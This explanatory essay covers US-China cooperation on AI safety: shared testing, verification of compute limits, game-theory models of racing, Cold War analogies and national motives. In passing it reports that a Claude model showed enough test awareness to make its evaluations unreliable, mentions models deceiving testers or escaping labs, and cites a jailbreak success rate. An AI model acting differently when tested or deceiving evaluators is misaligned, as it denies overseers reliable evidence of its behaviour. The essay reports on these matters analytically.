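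Bengio and colleagues point out that Boeing and Airbus compete for every sale but share information about air safety, because a crash makes people afraid of all aircraft. They think AI companies and governments could cooperate in the same way on risk thresholds and some kinds of testing. But they say developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. In those cases, a rule or some other incentive to use those methods would have helped more than additional shared research.

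### Which research rivals can share

Safety research can make AI more powerful. In one common technique, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind of answers those people prefer. This makes the model less likely to give harmful answers but also more useful, so a country that taught the method to a rival would also improve the rival's products.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) suggests that governments consider four dangers before they cooperate. Joint work could advance AI everywhere, including abilities that nobody should have. It could help the rival catch up or pull ahead. It could expose other national secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid. It could also give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The paper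 assesses four areas of research for these dangers.

| Research area | Example | Main danger | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Proving how much computing power a company used | Exposing details of chips, or a hidden flaw that lets one side cheat | Easier |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Each side pushes standards that favour its own companies | Easier |
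| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | The rival uses it to build stronger models, or tampers with it | Harder |
| Evaluations | Tests of hacking ability | Exposing weaknesses, or ways to get more out of a model | Harder |

Protocols look safe because officials mostly write down what both sides already know. Evaluations are riskier partly because testers look for ways to bring out a model's full ability. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which improved results on many tasks. Some developers later built this into their products. A tester who found a similar trick for hacking would also be giving it to the rival's hackers.

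Differences in risk within each area of research matter as much as those between areas. Chinese and American researchers could safely compare tests for bias or false statements. They could also share the software that runs tests, such as the British institute's Inspect, without sharing the test questions. A joint computing cluster would be much riskier, although it and the test software both count as infrastructure.

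Bucknall and colleagues set out to compare the dangers of cooperating on different subjects, not the benefits, so the subjects they judged safest may be among the least useful to work on together.

The safety techniques best suited to sharing work separately from the technology they make safe. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Engineers could explain the locks without revealing how the bombs worked. A method for protecting a model's weights from theft might also be suitable, if each side kept the details of its own defences secret.

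Scientists have long worked together with less supervision than diplomats. From 2017 until at least 2022, Chinese researchers were the most frequent foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, although most of those papers had no foreign co-authors.

### Sharing a test without sharing a model

Suppose American and Chinese testers give the same model 100 hacking tasks. The Americans let it try each task ten times and count the task as solved if any attempt works, while the Chinese allow only one attempt. If the model has a 20% chance of success on each try, and the tries are independent, it will solve about 20 tasks in the Chinese test and 89 in the American one. The two governments could then disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

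They could avoid this by agreeing on a written method that covers the type of task, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and what counts as success. Both sides would first try the method on an open-weight model, then find and fix mistakes until their scores matched. Each would then write its own secret tasks of similar difficulty and test its own unreleased models at home. Each side would tell the other only whether a model had passed an agreed threshold.

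Neither side would hand over a model, its test questions or access to its computers, so this avoids most of the dangers that Bucknall and colleagues describe. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects could begin this way. But the testers would still have to decide whether to share their best methods for getting models to show their hacking skill. Sharing them might help the other side build better attackers, while withholding them would make the common test understate what the models could do.

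Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Bengio and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a company that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI, found so much test awareness in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it could not treat its test results as reliable evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. Chinese and American testers could study this problem together on open models.

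A shared method cannot make a government honest. It could run the test properly, get an alarming result and report a reassuring one.

### Four ways to check a promise

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a government that wants to verify a limit on AI development has to find out whether the other side is telling the truth about the computing power it has declared, and whether it has any that it has not declared. The paper considers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, since checking every small computer would be impossible.

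| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of computing use | Figures that do not add up | Secret data centres and careful lies | The size and timing of training runs | Reports could start now, but technical checks on them are unfinished |
| Inspection of data centres | Extra chips, or activity that does not match the declaration | Sites the inspectors do not know about | Security systems, and perhaps models and data | Visits could start now, but monitoring devices need more work |
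| Monitoring built into chips | What a chip has run, and perhaps where it is | Older or altered chips | Models, data and code, if the security fails | Some features exist, but a government could probably defeat them |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Projects run by a few loyal people | Unrelated commercial or military secrets | Ready, but unreliable |

A declaration is useful when someone can check it against other evidence. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days. If its operator declares 5 million for training a model and 1 million for answering users, 1.2 million are unaccounted for. Inspectors could use power meters to estimate whether the chips were idle or working during those hours. They could also rerun a randomly chosen part of the declared training to see whether they get the same result.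 To do this, they would need a small computing cluster that both countries trust and a way to detect data or code designed to fool them.

Inspectors inside a data centre can count chips and attach devices that record the traffic between them. Engineers could add some of these devices to existing equipment, which matters because China and the United States already own a lot of it. But the inspectors would also see the site's security measures. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends building AI data centres away from other data centres and from sensitive military sites. Governments would have to plan for that years before they signed an agreement.

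Chips could record their own work in a form that inspectors could analyse without seeing the model. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually give the most exact answers, but each country would have to trust whoever made the chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. American officials would have similar doubts about monitoring features in a Huawei chip, so both countries would need a design that their own engineers could examine. They might also have to replace many older chips.

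Whistleblowers need no new technology and can reveal a secret data centre that sensors would miss. Electricians and cooling engineers would know about it, as well as AI researchers, and interviewers can ask several of them about the same project and compare their answers. But a government can choose loyal staff, and in both China and the United States a person who gave foreigners secret information could go to prison. Baker and colleagues suggest private channels that accept only reports about violations of the agreement. Both governments would also have to promise not to punish people who use these channels, and that promise would be hard to check too.

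Each country's spies would also look for violations. Spying needs no agreement, but a government may be unable to show other countries what its spies found without exposing how they found it.

Baker and colleagues conclude that governments could eventually combine such methods into several largely independent layers, so that a government would have to defeat all of them to cheat. They warn that governments could probably get around the technical layers until engineers have done much more work. Even perfect verification would show only that a country had followed the rule. If the rule limited the size of training runs, and a company found a way to build a dangerous model with fewer chips, inspectors would find no violation.

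### Why a ban needs more checking than a warning

A ban on very large training runs would require each government to believe that no such run was happening anywhere in the other country. Suppose a country has two million advanced chips and a banned run needs 50,000 of them for three months. Even if inspectors accounted for 97% of the chips, the missing 60,000 would be enough to break the ban. The country could also hide the run in a declared data centre by describing it as ordinary work for customers, or divide it among several sites.

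The inspectors would therefore need to track chips from the factory onward, monitor known data centres continuously and keep searching for hidden ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such a treaty and would have them also monitor smugglers and repair shops, where someone could collect enough chips for a secret cluster. Each government would want strong evidence before agreeing, because if it kept to the ban while its rival cheated, it could fall behind in a technology both consider vital.

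A promise to report incidents requires much less. In the hacked power company case, Chinese engineers could check an American warning against their own records without knowing how many chips the American developer owns or what else it is training. If the United States stays silent, China loses a useful warning but has not given up any of its own AI development in return.

A government cannot always tell when another country has failed to report an AI incident. If a model deceives its testers or nearly escapes from a laboratory, it may leave no trace abroad, and the other country would not know that a report was due. Whistleblowers could sometimes reveal such cases. A promise to report incidents can still be useful without complete verification because every honest warning helps, whereas a single secret training run could defeat the purpose of a ban.

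A rule that developers must test models before release falls between the two. Foreigners can test a Chinese open-weight model to check the company's claims, but only after its release. Closed American models are harder to check because their developers can change them or limit what outsiders see.

Some of the people who build frontier AI want governments to start developing the tools for stricter agreements now. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies warned that the world had no technical means to slow the whole field deliberately. They asked the American government to support an international effort to make a slowdown possible, but did not ask for one. Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, which organises the IDAIS meetings, had told 全球人工智能创新治理中心 in March that verification had become a central subject, and that research institutes and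 national laboratories in different countries should work together.

The Cold War offers a model for such work. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of checking a treaty that neither country had yet ratified. Bucknall and colleagues credit this Joint Verification Experiment with helping to advance arms control. Chinese and American engineers could run a similar test on a small computing cluster that held no secrets, with one team trying to hide a training run and the other trying to find it. Neither government appears to have proposed such an exercise.

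## Why rivals cooperate or compete

China and the United States could both prefer mutual restraint to a race and still end up racing, because each has to guess what the other will do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, can show how much trust or checking they would need to avoid a race, but not what either government wants. So far both have mostly acted out of limited self-interest. They accept narrow deals that require little of them, and neither has agreed to slow its own developers.

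### A game of restraint and racing

Suppose two countries each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or let them race, without knowing the other's decision. The table shows one country's payoffs, and the other faces the same choice. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is best because it gives researchers time to make AI safe. If only one country races, it gains a lead and the other falls behind, but both face a greater risk of disaster.

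If p is the probability that the other country shows restraint, then restraint yields 4p on average, while racing yields 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is better when 4p is greater than p + 2, so p must be above 2/3. A government that sees a 60% chance that the other will show restraint will therefore race, because it expects 2.6 from racing and 2.4 from restraint. If its rival reasons the same way, each gets 2 when both could have had 4.

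Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. Neither country wants to cheat if it trusts the other, so diplomacy can help just by making each more confident that the other will cooperate.

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the winner could gain lasting military superiority, racing pays 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2. Restraint still pays 4p, so racing is better at every value of p. Even a government certain that its rival will restrain itself gets 5 by racing and 4 by keeping its word. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust cannot solve it, because each side would gain by betraying the other's trust.

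People who disagree about whether the United States should race often disagree about which of these games it is playing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) begins with a prisoner's dilemma, which it attributes to people who want their country to be first to AGI (AI that matches the most competent people at every mental task). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the payoff for mutual racing because it makes catastrophe more likely. They also lower the payoff for racing alone until it is no higher than the payoff for mutual restraint, since a small lead may not let one country dominate another that can steal its models or sabotage its data centres.

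With their revised numbers, however, a government that even slightly doubts its rival will hold back would still do better by racing. They respond that a government's own choice affects how likely its rival is to race. A country that races gives its rival a reason to race too, while one that holds back can use diplomacy or threats to keep the other from racing.

Whether states race to build advanced AI depends as much on the risk of catastrophe as on the prize. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that racing toward AI far beyond human ability carries a 15% chance of disaster, and vary how bad each state thinks that disaster would be. Both states pause if they fear it enough, and both race if they fear it less and are close in ability. Between these cases, they may face a stag hunt, in which each is willing to pause only if it expects the other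 to, or the leader may pause while the other state races to overtake it. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which wants to prohibit such AI for now, but their results do not all favour a pause. In their model, the danger is greatest when the two states are nearly equal in ability, and the best Chinese AI systems are only months behind the American ones.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic result, in which the players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. A government's choice depends largely on whether it believes its own restraint would make the catastrophe less likely. If it expects its rival to cause the catastrophe anyway, holding back would not reduce its losses and would give up the chance of winning.

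### What detection can do

Suppose the two countries have agreed to restrain themselves, and a country that races alone still gets a payoff of 5. Let d be the probability that the other side detects the cheating in time and races too, which cuts the cheater's payoff to 2. The cheater's expected payoff is then 5(1 − d) + 2d, or 5 − 3d. Keeping the agreement gives a payoff of 4, so mutual restraint holds if d is greater than 1/3.

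Inspectors would not have to be perfect, but they would need a better chance of catching a cheat in time as the gain from racing alone grew. If racing alone were worth 10, that chance would have to be above 75%. A government that expects AI to decide who dominates the world will therefore demand much stricter checks than one that expects it to bring a temporary commercial lead.

Even with detection, the countries still need trust, because mutual racing remains stable too. When d is 1/2, detection turns the prisoner's dilemma back into a stag hunt, and each country should restrain itself only if it thinks the other is more than 2/3 likely to do the same, as in the first game.

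Any response to cheating also has to come before the cheater has won. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader that is six months ahead. If the leader stops, the follower needs twelve months to catch up, because it can no longer learn as much from the leader's advances. But both countries keep installing chips during an agreed pause, so either could reach the frontier faster if it secretly restarted. In the model, mutual restraint can last until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to nearly month 32, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These figures rest on assumed payoffs and are illustrations, not forecasts, but they suggest that a pause could become less stable even while both sides obeyed it, unless they kept improving their monitoring.

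### What the game leaves out

More than two groups can build dangerous AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, and warns that the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone. Companies also make most of the decisions about frontier models, and ministries disagree with each other, but a two-player game between countries treats each one as a single decision-maker.

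The rivals also have different incentives. A laggard may be tempted to use an unsafe system to catch up. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, it will wait to use one until it has caught up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. The European Union builds few frontier models, so it gives up less than China or the United States when it restricts them.

Real governments can also accept partial limits, for example by restricting AI that can design pathogens while competing to sell chatbots. They deal with each other repeatedly, so the prospect of later retaliation or reward can encourage them to keep their agreements. They also make mistakes, which the simple game leaves out. A false report of cheating, for example, could end an agreement that both sides had kept.

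*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment. When the risk of disaster is low, both race. When it is high, the leader can stop to let safety research catch up and still expect to be better off. At risk levels in between, either pattern can last. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to China and the United States. If so, the two governments' beliefs about risk could matter more than any promises they make to each other.

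### When knowing more about a rival is dangerous

More information does not always make a race safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

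In a hypothetical race, two teams each consider the other's victory as bad as a disaster, and their capabilities can range from 0 to 2. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 33%. If each knows both teams' capabilities, the risk rises to 42%.

A team that knows the size of its lead also knows how many safety precautions it can take without losing that lead. It can take every precaution if the lead is large, but will drop nearly all of them to stay ahead if its rival is close behind. Still, when the teams are less hostile and cutting corners matters more than skill, they can be safer if each knows both teams' capabilities than if each knows only its own.

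*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model by adding luck, so the stronger side does not always win. In this version, states compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, and take more risks with safety when they learn they are close. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless a small lead is very likely to decide the race. China and the United States already know roughly how close they are, because anyone can compare their released AI models.

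The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* have no agreement to verify, so these findings are not an argument against verification. Once rivals have agreed to go slowly, secrecy becomes the greater problem. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide what their unreleased models can do, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds. Inspectors could reduce both problems by reporting whether a country had broken a limit without revealing how strong its best model was.

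A warning about an accident can also reveal a company's progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models companies that find dangerous abilities more often in advanced projects, so a rival that hears a warning may decide to speed up. In the model, the most advanced companies have the most to lose from this and stay silent more often. Adding a confidential channel makes each public warning less likely to provoke a rival. The channel that China and the United States agreed to set up in September 2026 could not offer the same protection, because it would send the warning directly to the rival's government. The two governments therefore have a good reason to limit its notices to what the victim needs to defend itself.

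### The hotline and the rules for ships

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, some urgent messages between the American and Soviet leaders took many hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct hotline between Washington and Moscow. It carried typed messages, which were easier to translate accurately than speech. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to explain to Soviet leaders why American aircraft were flying toward the area.

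American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and sometimes collided or pointed guns at each other. An agreement of May 1972 required crews to keep a safe distance, signal what they were about to do and stop simulating attacks on each other's ships. Officers from the two navies met every year to go over what had gone wrong, and kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

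Neither agreement required the Soviet Union or the United States to give up a ship or a missile, and both countries went on building nuclear weapons for years. A government could gain from the hotline even if it was sure that its rival was racing, so it did not need the high level of trust that mutual restraint requires in the game. The AI incident channel is similar, so there is good reason to think it could work despite the present rivalry.

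Another 1972 treaty banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. A ban on dangerous AI would invite the same kind of cheating if it lacked good checks.

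The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Admirals could order their crews to behave differently, whereas the American and Chinese governments depend on private companies to tell them what a model has done. An AI agent is also harder to trace than a warship, which is large, flies a flag and belongs to one navy. The agent can run on rented computers in a third country, and if it uses an open-weight model, the person running it may have no connection to the developer. Naval officers on both sides agreed on what a collision was, but officials have yet to agree on what counts as an AI incident.

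A developer that explains how its model broke into a foreign network may reveal a new ability, whereas the American and Soviet navies could discuss a near-collision without revealing much about how their ships worked. The US-Soviet hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis, when both leaders feared that nuclear war could start within days. Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing in the spring of 2026, but nothing in AI has yet caused as much fear among leaders as that crisis did.

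### What China wants

Chinese leaders may simply be worried about the risks of AI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued in 2024 that views of AI safety among the Chinese elite were changing quickly. Chinese experts and Party writers have since published detailed warnings about loss of control, which support his view. Even Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which treats a Chinese lead in AI as a grave threat, accepts that more researchers in China's laboratories and policy community are concerned about safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found in 2025 that neither China's rhetoric nor its known investment showed that it was racing to build AGI.

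That finding is now dated, since Z.ai wants its next model to train itself. Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. The larger weakness in this account is that China's binding rules mostly govern content, and no official is known to have delayed a model because it was too dangerous.

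A more cynical explanation is that China talks about safety to isolate the United States or slow it down. Michael Caster warned that China's new institutions could spread Chinese ideas about state control, which partly supports this explanation. Roytburg observed that Xi's words at the White House let China present itself as the responsible party while Trump rejected global rules. China also gains when people associate safety with open access to chips. Anthropic suspects that Chinese officials who call American chip controls futile are trying to influence policymakers in Washington.

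China's response to Amodei in September 2026 does not fit the idea that it mainly wants to slow American companies. Amodei had just proposed in an essay that those companies slow down, which Leavy (2026) argued would help China in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Yet China's commerce ministry treated the essay as more evidence that the United States wants to dominate AI, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). A government that wanted above all to slow its rival might have welcomed the slowdown and rejected only the chip controls proposed with it. There is better evidence that China wants to isolate the United States diplomatically, particularly its new organisation in Shanghai, although China would also have commercial reasons to found one.

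Comments by Jake Sullivan and Sarah Kreps support a third explanation, limited self-interest. Sullivan had the impression that Chinese leaders felt less urgency about AI risk than the Americans did, and Kreps told ABC News that both countries fear a catastrophe but also want to compete. A government acting on limited self-interest would sign general principles, discuss emergencies and keep talking after new chip controls, while refusing to hold back its own industry, which is close to what China has done since 2023.

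Limited self-interest therefore explains the record best, but it is also the easiest explanation to defend, because it fits almost any agreement that requires little sacrifice. It does not predict what China would do if its leaders came to think a disaster was likely. Officials may also support the same proposal for different reasons. A scientist may fear losing control of AI, while a diplomat wants to embarrass Washington and a trade official wants chips.

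### What the United States wants

American officials can also cite evidence that their concern is real. They asked for the Geneva talks to discuss risk, and Bessent proposed the incident channel. If the administration cared only about winning, it would have little reason to help China's government respond to an accident.

Chinese critics think American talk of safety serves mainly to hold China back. Stan reported that Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, said Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China while openly seeking to slow it down and widen the American lead. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute added that once people believe AI will determine national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". The Commerce Department's rules partly support the critics' view, because the department cites the danger of misuse as a reason to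 deny China computing power but does not limit American companies in the same way.

The wish to contain China cannot fully explain Trump's policy, since he has also allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200 chip in return for a share of the revenue. Fear of AI explains even less of it. According to Roytburg, Trump wrote before meeting Xi in September that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice).

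Members of both parties in the US Congress want to beat China in AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which the Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said that "we want to win against China". A commission that advises Congress on China had already recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Chinese officials who read such statements have reason to think the United States is unlikely to cooperate.

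Limited self-interest again fits best, since neither the incident channel nor the planned exchange on testing would slow an American developer.

### Companies that use China as an argument

American companies have often cited China when opposing restrictions. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, OpenAI argued that some rules, including those on copyrighted material, would hurt America's chances in the race. At the hearing in 2025, Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". In an earlier essay, Amodei called substantially slowing AI untenable, partly because authoritarian countries would keep going if democracies stopped.

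Anthropic makes the strongest version of this argument. In a May 2026 paper, it proposes that the United States and its allies secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip controls and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies will release models without proper testing and governments will be afraid to regulate them. It says a large lead would give both more time and improve the prospects for safety talks with China. It also cites an American government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

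Tarun Chhabra, who led the American delegation in Geneva, later joined Anthropic. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) said that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap.

By September 2026, Amodei was using the same rivalry to argue for a slowdown that would preserve the American lead. AI's growing role in building its successors and that summer's attack on Hugging Face had convinced him of the need for one, and he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees, whatever its competitors did. He then wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments to seek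 a wider agreement with countries such as China.

Critics question both his evidence and his interests. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities the lead would cover, how long it would last and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. The last question matters most for the game, because the Chinese government is very unlikely to see a campaign for a two-year lead as restraint.

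Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his proposal. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models, and Roytburg noted that a few rich companies could most easily meet the testing rules Anthropic wants. These commercial interests are a good reason not to let the companies decide by themselves how serious the Chinese threat is. They don't prove that Amodei is insincere, since a company can profit from a policy that is also right.

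A slowdown would not necessarily let China win the AI race. In Gan's example, a leader six months ahead could stop completely and keep its lead for a year. But Gan also finds that some limits on the leader alone could increase global risk, because the follower might catch up just as AI became most dangerous. A short slowdown is therefore easier to defend than a long one that China does not join.

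### Evidence that would separate the motives

The best evidence on these questions would come from choices in which different motives lead to different actions. Speeches cannot settle them, because a worried government and a cynical one would both say that people must control AI.

| Main motive | What China would do | What the United States would do |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about shared danger | Hold back a dangerous open-weight model without asking for chips in return | Require its own companies to delay a dangerous model, even if China gained ground |
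| Slowing or isolating the rival | Support rules that restrain closed American models but exempt its own open ones | Keep tightening chip controls even if China accepted and obeyed strict safety limits |
| Limited self-interest | Use the incident channel but reject limits on its developers | Use the incident channel but reject limits on its developers |

One such act would not be conclusive. Either China or the United States might hold back or delay a model to keep a useful weapon for its own hackers. The evidence would be stronger if the government also gave victims the information they needed to defend themselves and applied the same rule to its army and intelligence services. An early warning about an embarrassing accident that the other side had not noticed would be particularly strong evidence of concern, because staying silent would have been easier.

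If American AI companies say they cannot slow down because China is close behind, they should become more willing to slow down as the American lead grows. A company that gained the lead it had asked for and still refused to slow down would show that China had not been its main reason. Support for a verified agreement with China would be good evidence of a company's sincerity if the agreement would make it lose sales or its place ahead of other American companies.
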